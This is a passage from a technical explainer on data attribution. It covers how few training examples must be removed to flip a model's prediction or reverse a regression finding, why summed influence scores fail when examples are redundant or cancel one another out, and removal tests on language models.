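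A failed flip is also easier to explain. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the gap between influence functions and retraining in neural networks to five sources:

- retraining starts from fresh weights, while influence functions describe small changes around the current ones;
- the stabilising term in the Hessian keeps the estimate close to the original model;
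- training often stops before it converges;
- the estimate treats the effect of removal as linear;
- the calculation only approximates the inverse Hessian.

If a logistic regression has converged and has few enough features to invert the Hessian exactly, the linear approximation is the only remaining source of error when predicting the effect of removing examples. If a test prediction was expected to flip after retraining but doesn't, that approximation was wrong.

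Convex models also allow a different test, in which the experimenter uses the scores to predict how many examples must be removed, removes that many, and retrains once.

### Reversing an economic finding

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, used this approach to ask whether dropping less than 1% of a sample could reverse a published result in economics. They used influence functions to predict how much dropping each observation would change the estimate, and added up the largest effects in the chosen direction until the total was enough to reverse the finding. Then they refit the model without those observations.

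One example is a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The original regression estimated that access to loans changed household profit by −4.55 dollars every two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. The method predicted that dropping one household would raise the estimate by 4.95, to 0.40, and refitting without it gave 0.4. Dropping 15 households gave an estimate of 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant result of the opposite sign.

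The original Mexican estimate was not statistically significant, but even precise estimates can be sensitive to removing a few data points. In a study of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, in Oregon, insurance increased the number of days of good mental health per month by an estimated 2.08, with a standard error of 0.64. Dropping 123 people, 0.57% of the sample, changed the estimate to −0.06. Broderick and colleagues attempted three changes for each of seven health outcomes, using two regression methods: reversing the sign, removing the significance, and producing a significant result of the opposite sign. On refitting, 40 of the 42 attempts succeeded, and the two that failed were both attempts to produce a significant opposite result.

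A small removal set can exist even when the data contain no outliers and the finding is not due to chance. If the influence scores follow a normal distribution, dropping the most influential 1% of N observations moves an estimate by about 0.0266 × √N standard errors, which is 0.8 for 1,000 observations and 3.9 for 22,000. The shift grows in these units because more data shrink the standard error but not the effect of dropping a fixed share of the data.

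Researchers have since applied the method in other fields. Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, found hundreds of gene-level results that could be changed by dropping a single cell. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied it to leaderboards that use a form of logistic regression to rank competitors from pairwise contests. Dropping 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two language models. For each of nine datasets, including basketball and tennis results, the method found a set of contests to drop, and refitting the ranking without that set changed the leader in all nine.

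### From a regression coefficient to one prediction

In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed to Flip this Prediction?*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) looked for the smallest removal set for individual predictions of a text classifier. They trained regularised logistic regressions on word counts and on numerical representations of each text from the language model BERT. Each classifier chooses between two labels by comparing a predicted probability with a threshold, usually 0.5. They counted any change of predicted label as a flip, including one that corrects a mistake.

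Their first algorithm is close to the procedure of Broderick and colleagues, though they developed it independently:

1. Estimate how much deleting each training example would change the query's predicted probability.
2. Sort the examples so that those that most support the current prediction come first.
3. Add up the estimated changes in that order until the probability crosses the threshold.
4. Return the examples added so far, or report failure if the sum never crosses.

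Suppose the classifier gives a film review a 0.62 probability of being positive, and the largest estimated changes are −0.05, −0.04, −0.03 and −0.01. The predicted probability falls to 0.57, 0.53, 0.50 and then 0.49, so the algorithm returns four training reviews.

The second algorithm starts with the set found by the first and looks for a smaller subset. It updates the parameters to approximate a model trained without that set, and recalculates the Hessian on the remaining data. It then re-estimates each example's effect, sorts the examples, and adds up the new estimates until the probability crosses the threshold. If this takes fewer examples, the smaller set becomes the new candidate and the process repeats. The algorithm took 2.3 passes on average.

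Neither search involves retraining. Using word-count features, the first algorithm took 5 seconds in total for the 872 test reviews and the second took 239. Checking the result then requires retraining one classifier per query, compared with up to 160 networks in the CIFAR-10 grid search.

Yang and colleagues tested both algorithms on five tasks. The percentages below are shares of all test examples, and the set sizes are averages over the test examples for which the algorithm found a set.

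| Task | Features | Average set size, first algorithm | Average set size, second algorithm | Set found | Flipped, first algorithm | Flipped, second algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | Word counts | 247 | 151 | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Movie reviews | BERT | 484 | 303 | 79% | 76% | 72% |
| Essay grades | Word counts | 352 | 134 | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| Essay grades | BERT | 484 | 135 | 9% | 9% | 8% |
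| Joy or sadness | Word counts | 500 | 345 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Joy or sadness | BERT | 524 | 327 | 83% | 78% | 71% |
| Hate speech | Word counts | 808 | 415 | 67% | 65% | 60% |
| Hate speech | BERT | 546 | 239 | 53% | 49% | 44% |
| Tweet sentiment | Word counts | 345 | 177 | 99% | 98% | 91% |
| Tweet sentiment | BERT | 858 | 569 | 90% | 73% | 68% |

The average removal set for movie reviews had 151 examples, or 2.2% of the 6,920 training reviews. Many sets had only tens of examples. The averages also include sets whose removal did not flip the prediction, so they are not average upper bounds on the data support.

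### Why the smaller sets fail more often

The second algorithm finds smaller sets in every row, but removing them flips fewer predictions in eight of the ten rows. On tweets with BERT features, it found sets for 90% of predictions and flipped 68%, so about a quarter of its sets failed, compared with about a fifth for the first algorithm.

The way the second algorithm updates its estimates may explain this. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training data from regularised logistic regressions. Summed influences ranked the groups' actual effects well (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99) but usually underestimated their size. If the sum is too small, the first algorithm deletes more examples than necessary, and the prediction still flips.

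The second algorithm can err in the other direction, because it estimates each example's effect as if the whole set had already been removed. The updated model fits the removed examples less well, so their gradients tend to be larger and their estimated effects larger too.

Suppose a query's probability must fall by 0.15 for the prediction to flip. The first deletion lowers it by 0.001, and this effect grows by 0.00001 with every further deletion, so the prediction flips after about 100 deletions. The first algorithm uses the initial effect and returns 0.15/0.001 = 150 examples, which is more than enough. The second algorithm uses the effect of one more deletion after those 150, which is 0.0025, and returns 0.15/0.0025 = 60. Deleting those 60 examples lowers the probability by only about 0.078, so the prediction doesn't flip.

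The first algorithm's sum tends to be too small, but it can also be too large. The algorithm also failed on tweets with BERT features, and its sum must have been too large for the queries where it failed, assuming that the retrained classifiers had converged.

A full Newton step gives a more accurate estimate by recalculating the Hessian without the removed set and taking one optimisation step from the original parameters. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) analyses logistic regression with random features and large training sets. When the number of features d is much larger than the number of removals k, the Newton step's error is smaller than that of influence functions by a factor of roughly √(d/k). With 800 features and 8 removals, that factor is about 10. But the step needs a new Hessian for every candidate set, so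 the experimenter can't find the best set just by sorting scores.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) still adds up the influences of individual examples, but first divides each one by 1 − h, where h measures how much that example contributes to the Hessian. In logistic regressions on image, text and audio features, these sums were much closer to retraining results than sums of ordinary influences were. Using them in the first algorithm might give smaller sets with fewer failed flips.

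### No set found, or a set that does not flip

The two kinds of failure mean different things. When the algorithm finds a set but retraining without it doesn't flip the prediction, that set is not enough, though a slightly larger set or a different set of the same size might be. When the algorithm finds no set, there are no examples to remove before retraining, so the prediction has not been tested.

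A removal set normally exists even when the method reports "no set found", because deleting nearly all the examples with the predicted label would normally change the prediction. Broderick and colleagues take this result to mean that removing a small share of the data wouldn't change the prediction, because the approximation would have found such a set. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) showed that this is too optimistic. Even in ordinary linear regression with one explanatory variable, summed scores can miss a removal set of less than 1% of the data, because examples can mask one another's influence. The only method that passed all the paper's tests deletes one observation at a time and refits after each deletion.

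The way Yang and colleagues calculate the scores creates another obstacle for confident predictions. Both algorithms add up changes in probability, using the slope of the probability curve at the original prediction. That slope is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. The curve is almost flat near 0 and 1, so the sum makes the threshold seem much further away than it is:

| Original probability | Change in log-odds that the sum requires | Actual change needed to reach 0.5 |
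|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 49 | 4.6 |

At a predicted probability of 0.99, the algorithm requires about eleven times the necessary effect and may run out of useful examples before reaching that threshold. Summing changes in log-odds would avoid this problem.

This may help explain why the algorithms found a set for only about 10% of test essays. Class imbalance can't be the whole explanation. Only a tenth of the essays had the top grade, but the hate speech data are almost as unbalanced, and the algorithms found sets for more than half of those queries. The essay classifiers separate the two classes much better, with 97% accuracy, so many of their predictions are probably close to 0 or 1.

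### Support size and confidence

Flipping a confident prediction generally required removing more training examples, but the relationship was loose. Yang and colleagues found many test examples where the classifier was moderately or highly confident, yet removing a small set of training examples would flip its prediction. They conclude that the size of the set provides information beyond the predicted probability.

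The number of training examples that must be removed to flip a prediction depends both on how far the prediction is from the threshold and on how much each example contributes. A classifier that uses word counts might be confident about a review because of one rare word that appeared in only three training reviews, and deleting those three could be enough to flip the prediction. Another review might get the same probability from common words whose weights depend on hundreds of examples, so flipping it could take many more removals.

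Some of the correlation may come from the method itself, because the flat probability curve inflates the estimated set size for confident predictions. These predictions could have less support in the training data than the estimates suggest. Yang and colleagues also say they have not established what a small set implies about a prediction's reliability.

### Using a removal set to contest a decision

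In one case, the classifier labelled a positive film review negative, although the review praised the film for rising above its "sex drugs and show tunes plot". Removing a single training example corrected the prediction. That example was a negative review describing a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy", which shares some words with the first review but has little else in common with it.

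Yang and colleagues suggest that people could use such sets to challenge automated decisions. In their essay data, human graders gave an A to an essay about a brave cyclist, but the classifier did not give it the top grade. Removing one training essay, about the mood of a memoir, would have changed the classifier's decision. The student could argue that the memoir essay was irrelevant and should not have decided the grade.

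Deleting accurate and relevant examples can also overturn a correct prediction, so the flip alone doesn't settle the dispute. Someone still has to judge whether the examples in the set are mislabelled or irrelevant. If a label is wrong, correcting it may be better than deleting the example. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) study that alternative in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*.

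Yang, Jain and Wallace also caution that several different sets may each flip the same prediction. Even two sets of the smallest possible size may have no examples in common. The algorithms return only one set, so a student who finds nothing wrong with its members might have had a strong case against another set that was never returned. If training is random, the set may also depend on the seed, so two equally valid training runs could give the student different essays to dispute.

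## Redundancy: why the top-ranked examples may not be the smallest set

A removal test deletes the k training examples with the highest scores. If a group's effect is the sum of its members' separate effects, no other set of k examples can have a larger effect, and the shortest top section of the ranking whose removal flips the query's prediction is also the smallest set that flips it. Most attribution methods assume this property, called additivity. Influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and datamodels all score a group by adding up its members' scores.

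Additivity fails when training examples can replace one another. Suppose the horse photograph has a margin of 1.3 and depends on four training images, A, A′, B and C. A and A′ are copies of the same picture, and B and C have nothing in common with them or with each other.

| Images deleted | Fall in margin | New margin |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, or A′ alone | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| B alone | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C alone | 0.4 | 0.9 |
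| B and C | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| A and A′ | 1.6 | −0.3 |

Removing A alone does little because the network can learn the same thing from A′. Even a method that perfectly estimated the effect of removing each image on its own would rank B and C first, and the prediction would flip only after all four images were removed. The estimated support would be 4, although the data support is 2.

### Identical copies in a linear regression

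Linear regression has an exact formula for this effect, which Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derive for any number of copies. The model predicts a number xᵀθ from an example's features x, and training minimises the squared error. Write N for the sum of xxᵀ over the training set, r for an example's residual (its prediction minus its label), and q for the query's features. The example's leverage is

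h = xᵀN⁻¹x,

which measures how much an example controls its own prediction. With a leverage of 0.2, raising the example's label by 1 raises the model's prediction for it by 0.2.

Suppose the training set contains c identical copies of one example, and an experimenter deletes them all. Least squares requires the products of features and residuals to sum to zero over the training set. Under the old parameters θ, the examples that remain sum to −c·x·r, so the new parameters θ′ must make up the difference:

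(N − c·xxᵀ)(θ′ − θ) = c·x·r.

Multiplying N − c·xxᵀ by N⁻¹x gives (1 − ch)x, which solves the equation. The query's prediction changes by

c · qᵀN⁻¹x·r / (1 − ch).

For a single example, c is 1 and the influence estimate is qᵀN⁻¹x·r, so the true effect is the influence estimate divided by 1 − h. The estimate is too small because it uses the Hessian of the full training set, and deleting an example also removes its contribution to the Hessian. Dividing the effect of deleting c copies by the effect of deleting one gives

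c(1 − h) / (1 − ch).

With four copies and a leverage of 0.2 each, the ratio is 4 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 16. If deleting one copy moves the prediction by 1, deleting all four moves it by 16. The four separate effects sum to 4, and the four influence estimates sum to only 3.2.

Hu and colleagues call this amplification. It has no upper limit, because as ch approaches 1, the copies become the only data that determine some combination of the parameters. When ch is small, amplification hardly matters. Leverages in a regression sum to the number of features, so with 10 features and 50,000 examples the average is 0.0002. Deleting four copies of an example with that leverage has an effect only 0.06% larger than the sum of their individual effects.

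A large cluster can still be a problem when each member's leverage is tiny. A thousand copies with leverage 0.0009 each have a combined leverage of 0.9, and deleting them all has about ten times the sum of their individual effects. Hundreds of horses in a similar pose might behave somewhat like this, although the formula covers only exact copies. This amplification may also help explain why summed influences usually underestimated group effects in Koh and colleagues' experiments.

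### Near-duplicates in images and text

Training on random subsets reveals some of this redundancy. Suppose the training set contains several copies of an example, and any one of them is enough to raise a margin by 1. When all the copies are present, deleting one has no effect. In random halves of the data, a copy makes a difference only if all the others are missing, which happens with probability 1/2 for two copies and 1/8 for four. A datamodel would therefore give each of two copies a weight of about 1/2, and these weights would add up to the true effect of removing both. Four copies would get about 1/8 each, which adds up to only half of the true effect, and the weights of ten copies would add up to about 2% of it. This partial sensitivity to redundancy may have contributed to datamodels' strong results in removal tests.

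Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, studied the effect of near-duplicates in text. They trained 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these records, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 formed 100 groups, each made up of an original and four variants with one token of the answer changed at random. For each record, they measured how much including it in training lowered the model's loss on that same record.

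| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a record on its own loss | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| Overlap between generated and true answer (BLEU) | 0.070 | 0.363 |

If any one record in a group of five could fully replace the others, the calculation above predicts an effect of about 0.09 for each record. The measured effect was 0.495, which suggests that the variants only partly replaced one another. The models also reproduced answers that had near-duplicates much more closely than those without, so a lower single-record score went with more memorisation.

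CIFAR-10 also contains natural near-duplicates. Meeus and colleagues repeated the analysis on 20,000 of its images and looked for images on which the two largest influences were almost equal. In the closest case, the image's influence on itself was 0.6680 and a near-duplicate's influence on it was 0.6681. A leave-one-out score would understate the importance of both images.

In language models, redundancy can also distort the scores themselves. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 50 invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, with each fact stated in 1 to 50 differently worded documents. With N documents per fact, the paper measured the share of those documents that appeared in a method's top N. As N rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, and from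 0.70 to 0.45 for influence functions. Keyword search did well throughout, because the made-up names linked each question to its documents.

The additivity assumption cannot explain this failure, because the experiment only ranked single documents. Yu and colleagues attribute it to two features of the scores. A document's score is an average over all its tokens, but only a few of them express the fact. The gradient for each token also shrinks when the model predicts that token confidently, because it scales with 1 − p, the same factor that may have caused TRAK to miss the planted backdoor images. Repeating a fact probably makes the model more confident about it, which shrinks the factor further.

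Removing the factor and averaging only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens gave nearly perfect retrieval on the function task for three methods, including influence functions. Removing the factor also helped in a removal test on FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark of factual questions. At the largest budget, deleting TRAK's top-ranked documents and retraining lowered accuracy by 8% with the original scores and by 40% with the corrected scores.

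### When a second deletion undoes part of the first

Deleting two examples can also have a smaller effect than deleting only one of them, even if each deletion alone moves the prediction in the desired direction. Suppose a straight line fitted to the five points below predicts −1.8 at x = 0, and an experimenter wants to raise that prediction.

| x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
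| Label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Change in prediction when deleted alone | +0.80 | +0.11 | −0.45 | −1.14 | +1.90 |

The points at 2 and −2 have the largest positive effects, which add up to 2.70. But deleting both raises the prediction by only 1.80, less than deleting the point at 2 alone. The point at 2 lowers the right end of the line and raises the left end above the point at −2, so the point at −2 pulls the line down. Once the point at 2 is deleted, the line flattens and passes below the point at −2, so deleting that point as well lowers the prediction.

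Hu and colleagues call this "cancellation". They prove that it can make a selection based on individual effects fail even when those effects are exact. More accurate single-example scores therefore wouldn't prevent the failure, which comes from choosing all the examples at once.

*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in a simpler sense, for helpful and harmful examples in the same group whose scores offset each other. A group's scores could sum to nearly zero because every member has a weak effect or because strong effects balance out. In the paper's experiments, the sum tended to be less accurate for groups whose members' scores varied more. Accuracy was measured against a calculation that keeps the new model close to the original, not against full retraining. Offsetting scores matter less in a removal test than in the LDS, because a removal list normally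 contains only examples that the method scores as helpful.

### Refitting after every deletion

Adaptive greedy selection deals with cancellation by deleting the example with the largest effect, refitting the model, rescoring the remaining examples and repeating. For the five points, it deletes the point at 2 first. After the refit, deleting the point at −2 would lower the prediction by 0.10, so the procedure deletes the point at −1 instead.

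| Selection rule | Points deleted | Rise in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Two largest single effects | 2 and −2 | 1.80 |
| Refit after each deletion | 2 and −1 | 2.01 |
| Check every pair | −2 and −1 | 3.47 |

Refitting improves on the simple ranking but misses the best pair, the points at −2 and −1. Their individual effects add up to only 0.91, but together they hold down the left end of the line. Adaptive selection cannot find this pair because it never reverses its first deletion.

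Adaptive selection has the same problem with the four horse images, because it deletes B first, then C, and reaches A and A′ last. Hu and colleagues prove that adaptive selection finds the best pair in their cancellation setting if that pair includes the example with the largest single effect. They also show that it can fail when the best set is a cluster of copies. This failure limits the finding by Huang and colleagues that deleting one observation at a time and refitting was the only method to pass all their tests.

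Hu and colleagues compared adaptive selection with a one-pass ranking on three tasks, using 50 test examples for each:

- a linear regression that predicts the strength of concrete from 1,030 samples;
- a logistic regression on 3,254 examples from two classes of synthetic waveforms;
- a small neural network trained on 5,000 handwritten digits.

On every task and at every removal size, adaptive selection produced a larger average effect and won on more of the test examples. The advantage on the neural network held in repeat runs with other seeds, though the share of wins varied. Effects on the two classification tasks were measured as changes in the log-odds of the correct class, so the results don't show how many more predictions would flip.

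Another experiment shows when refitting starts to help. It used a regression dataset of 1,000 points with two clusters of 50 on opposite sides of the true relationship. One-pass ranking and adaptive selection did about equally well up to 50 deletions. Beyond that, the one-pass ranking had removed one whole cluster but still relied on scores computed before the removal, and adaptive selection did clearly better.

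The neural network experiment needed several shortcuts. The experimenters deleted five images per round, averaged the scores of five networks, and continued training from the previous round's weights. Selecting up to 50 images for each of 50 queries still took about 28 hours. At the same rate, a CIFAR-10 budget of 1,280 images would take 256 rounds. With five networks, that is 1,280 training runs per query, whereas the grid search by Ilyas and colleagues takes at most 160.

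### Correcting the sum for interactions

A cheaper approach is to keep the original model and add a correction to the sum. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, estimate the effect of deleting a group as

gᵀd + ½ dᵀFd,

where d is the sum of the parameter shifts that influence functions predict for the group's members, and g and F are the first and second derivatives of the measured output. The first term is the usual sum of influences. The second contains a term for every pair of examples. When the output is a loss that curves upwards, pairs that shift the parameters in similar directions increase the predicted loss by more than their separate effects suggest.

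The experimenters tested the estimate on groups of similar examples, where they expected simple sums to do worst, in six combinations of dataset and model. The correction improved the rank correlation with retraining in all six, by up to 0.67. This is good evidence that interactions matter in such groups, but they chose the groups in advance, so the result doesn't show that the correction finds smaller removal sets.

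The correction also depends on which output the experimenter measures. A linear regression's prediction has no second derivative with respect to the parameters, so F is zero and the correction would miss the factor of 16 entirely. The interaction here comes from how the parameters respond to the deletions, which an earlier method by Basu and colleagues expands to second order. For the four copies, that method would predict a group effect of about 5.8 times the single effect, which is closer to 16 than the plain sum of influences (3.2) but still far too low. Heo and colleagues found the earlier method unstable on neural networks.

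Redundancy has the opposite effect when someone uses the scores to choose training data. A second copy of an example adds little once the training set has the first, so the sum of the individual scores overestimates the group's value. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 examples to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Selecting the examples with the highest individual influence gave an average score of 57.3 across seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for random selection. Including the interaction term, which penalises similarity when adding examples, raised the average to 66.9.

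A short list of influential examples shown to a user as an explanation has a similar problem. According to *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026), the most influential examples often form clusters in feature space, and a bonus for diversity can favour outliers. Diversity itself can be harmful in a removal set, because if only one member of each cluster is deleted, the others still supply the same information.

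### Greedy selection by information

The information scores of Tailor and colleagues also account for overlap. For information gain, the method starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the example that most reduces the remaining uncertainty about the query. For information loss, it repeatedly deletes the example whose removal most increases that uncertainty. Both procedures update the scores after each choice without retraining the network.

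Both rules can miss a pair of copies. Suppose the query's output is the sum of two unknown quantities, each with a variance of 1 before training. Training examples A and A′ each measure the first quantity with a noise variance of 0.1, and B measures the second with a noise variance of 0.5. After training on all three, the variance of the output is 0.38. Deleting A and A′ raises it to 1.33, more than deleting any other pair.

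Greedy information loss deletes B first because that raises the variance to 1.05, while deleting A raises it only to 0.42. It then deletes A, which brings the variance to 1.09. Greedy information gain chooses A first because A is the most informative example on its own, then B because A′ would add little to A. Although A and B would be the better pair to train on, they are the worse pair to delete, and both methods select them.

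Greedy selection by information gain is guaranteed to find a set with at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest information gain possible for a set of that size. Information gain measures what a model would learn from the set alone. Information loss, which measures what the model would lose without the set, is closer to what a removal test measures, but it has no such guarantee.

In the CIFAR-10 removal test, information gain flipped the most queries at small and medium budgets, and information loss did slightly better at the largest. Removing whole clusters may matter more at large budgets, which would explain this result, but the difference was too small to tell. The main comparison also used greedy selection for the information scores and one-pass rankings for the baselines, so the information scores may have done better because of the scores, the selection rule or both.

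### Exact search, and the models it covers

For some simple regressions, it is possible to find the best set of any size without checking every combination. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, start from the slope of a regression with one explanatory variable and no intercept. Deleting a set S raises the slope by

(sum of x·r over S) / (sum of x² over the examples that remain).

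The numerator and the denominator each add up over examples, but their ratio does not. The algorithm avoids this difficulty by guessing the best achievable ratio and improving the guess:

1. Start with a guess of 0.
2. Give each example the score x·r + guess × x².
3. Take the k highest-scoring examples and calculate the true rise in slope from deleting them.
4. Use that rise as the next guess, and repeat until the set stops changing.

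Whether a set can beat a fixed guess depends only on a sum of scores, so taking the top k is right at each step. In the following example, B and B′ are copies, and we want to find the best pair to delete.

| Example | x·r | x² | Rise in slope when deleted alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| B | 1.8 | 4 | 0.30 |
| B′ | 1.8 | 4 | 0.30 |
| C | −6.6 | 1 | −0.73 |

With a guess of 0, A and one of the copies have the two highest scores, and deleting them raises the slope by 4.8/5 = 0.96. With a guess of 0.96, A scores 3.96 and each copy scores 5.64, so the algorithm switches to B and B′. Deleting that pair raises the slope by 3.6/2 = 1.80. The next round selects the same pair, so the search ends. Adaptive greedy selection would delete A first and end with an increase of 0.96.

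Konrad and Kuschnig illustrate the same failure with five points and three deletions. Greedy selection first deletes the point with the largest single effect. The best set is the three leftmost points. Each has a smaller effect alone, but deleting all three makes the fitted line flat. Greedy selection can't choose this set because the first point it deletes isn't one of the three.

In simulations small enough to check every set, the algorithm found the best one in all of the more than 10,000 datasets tested for each design. It took less than 200 milliseconds to choose 100,000 deletions from a million observations, and the search needed at most six rounds.

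The result is exact for the slope on one explanatory variable and for predictions proportional to that slope. A regression can include other variables if the analyst first subtracts the part of the outcome and of the explanatory variable that those other variables predict, then keeps the adjusted values fixed during the deletions. If deleting data would also change the adjustment, the set is exact only for the simplified problem with fixed values. The result doesn't cover logistic regression or neural networks, so it doesn't give the exact data support for any of the classifiers in the removal tests described so far.

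Where the method does apply, it can be run for one deletion, then two, and so on until the conclusion changes. That number of deletions is the exact size of the smallest set. Retraining along a single ranking cannot rule out a smaller set. Konrad and Kuschnig examined seven trials of small loans, including the Mexican one. Deleting a single observation reversed the sign of the estimated effect in two of them, and 15 or fewer deletions were enough in each of the seven.

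The best set of one size often did not contain the best set of the next smaller size. In a trial from Mongolia, the best set for lowering the estimated effect changed abruptly at one size, and from that size on, greedy selection lowered the estimate much less than the best set did. In the other six trials, greedy selection often came close to the largest possible change in the estimate, even when it chose different observations. A greedy search can therefore give a reasonable estimate of how fragile a result is and still select the wrong examples, which matters more to a student contesting a grade.

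### Testing the score and the selection rule together

A brittleness curve depends on both the scores and the rule that turns them into a removal set. In the four-image example, a similarity ranking might put A and A′ first because they look most like the query. Removing images in that order would flip the prediction after two deletions, while following perfect single-image scores would take four. The similarity ranking would therefore do better on the removal test, even though it doesn't estimate the effect of any deletion.

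The same mechanism might partly explain why the similarity ranking by Singla and colleagues works, because such a ranking tends to place near-duplicates next to each other. The LDS rarely tests the removal of a whole cluster. For example, if an image has four copies, a random half of the data lacks all of them only about 6% of the time. Hu and colleagues also object that the LDS assumes additivity, so a method could score well by fitting that assumption rather than by attributing predictions more accurately.

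To separate the quality of the scores from the effect of the selection rule, an experimenter could apply the same set of selection rules to every method's scores. Adaptive selection takes too much compute for most networks, but the experimenter could instead group near-duplicate training images in advance, add up each method's scores within each group, and delete whole groups. If a method does much better under this rule, its scores had identified useful examples, but copies of those examples had stayed in the training set. If it doesn't improve, its scores were more likely poor to begin with.

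Redundancy also makes it harder to interpret a prediction that doesn't flip. If the horse photograph keeps its predicted label after 1,280 training images are deleted, the ranking may have been wrong, or it may have picked the right kind of image while enough similar ones remained. Scoring the training set again with the retrained network would help distinguish these cases. If the new top-ranked images closely resemble the deleted ones, they probably kept the prediction from changing, and a second round of deletions can test that.

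## Language models and image generators: measuring a shift instead of a flip

A flip requires a correct label, and a generated paragraph or picture has none. After deleting the top-ranked examples and retraining, an experimenter can only measure how far the model's behaviour has moved. For text, the usual measure is the drop in the probability the model assigns to a fixed passage after retraining. For images, it is the difference between the pictures that the original and retrained models generate from the same random noise. Experimenters can still test language models for flips when the query is a question with a right answer, as in *Daunce*.

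### Loss and perplexity

A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a passage, based on the tokens before it. The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability of the token that actually comes next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0001, so the perplexity is

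0.0001^(−1/4) = 10,

the same as if the model had faced ten equally likely tokens each time. If a deletion lowers the last probability to 0.0025, the perplexity rises to 14.1.

Experimenters score a fixed passage because newly generated text is hard to compare. Once the retrained model generates one different token, everything after it may differ too, even if the model has hardly changed.

Like the margin, the loss can move in either direction, and a rise after a deletion means the deleted examples were helping. The loss also registers effects much too small to change any answer. But averaging over tokens can hide a change that matters to the reader. If a deletion halves the probability of one name in a 512-token passage, the passage's perplexity rises by only 0.14%.

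### Deleting a tenth of WikiText-2

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ALinFiK*, ran a perplexity-based removal test on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, cut into chunks of 512 tokens. Each method ranked the chunks once for the whole test set. The researchers then deleted the top 10%, retrained with five seeds and averaged the perplexities.

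They compared random deletion with four rankings:

- BM25 is a keyword search that ignores the model.
- LoGra, a method from 2024, computes influence functions from gradients that it has compressed with random matrices.
- RapidIn compares compressed gradients without the Hessian.
- ALinFiK computes gradient dot products for a random tenth of the chunks, then trains a small BERT model to recognise high-scoring chunks from their text alone.

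| Chunks deleted | Average perplexity | Rise over full data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.660 | |
| Random 10% | 19.679 | 0.10% |
| Top 10% by BM25 | 19.681 | 0.11% |
| Top 10% by LoGra | 19.708 | 0.24% |
| Top 10% by RapidIn | 19.715 | 0.28% |
| Top 10% by ALinFiK | 19.717 | 0.29% |

Deleting the top examples from the best ranking raised perplexity about three times as much as random deletion, but both rises are tiny. The text gives only averages over the five seeds, not the spread, so a reader cannot tell directly which gaps are larger than the noise.

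The difference between two five-seed averages has a standard error of √(2/5), or 0.63, times the standard deviation of a single run. For the gap of 0.037 between ALinFiK and random deletion to reach two standard errors, that standard deviation must be below 0.030. It must be below 0.007 for the gap between ALinFiK and LoGra to do so, and below 0.001 for the gap between ALinFiK and RapidIn. Runs that start from the same pretrained weights tend to vary less than runs from scratch, so the lead over random deletion may well be real. The order of the top two methods is much more doubtful. The practical case for ALinFiK depends little on that order, because Pan and colleagues report that it runs in 5 minutes, against 1.3 hours for RapidIn and 38.5 hours for LoGra.

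Pretraining may also explain why the rises are so small. Llama had already learned from a huge amount of text, probably including much of Wikipedia, and deleting WikiText-2 chunks from later training cannot remove that knowledge. The test set also covers many subjects, so no single tenth of the training data is likely to be essential to all of it.

The 0.29% rise in perplexity is measured per token, and the change looks larger when measured over a whole chunk. The retrained model gives a typical 512-token chunk about 23% of the probability it had before, compared with about 61% after random deletion. Neither measure shows whether the model has lost anything important.

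### Checking single deletions and single training steps

*LoRIF* builds on LoGra. It stores each compressed gradient as a product of two thin matrices, which takes less space and so allows milder compression. Its single-deletion experiment used GPT-2 small, 1,024 training examples, 50 deletions and 50 seeds. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects of the 50 deletions, averaged over queries, was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGra.

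An experiment like this needs a continuous measure, because deleting one example would almost never flip an answer. It also covers a different part of the ranking from a removal test, because the 50 examples were chosen at random and few of them are likely to be at the top of any query's list.

*LoRIF* removes examples from the full corpus in a separate experiment and treats this as a check on how useful the scores are for selecting data. The WikiText-2 test can reasonably be read the same way, since it used one shared ranking for all the test passages.

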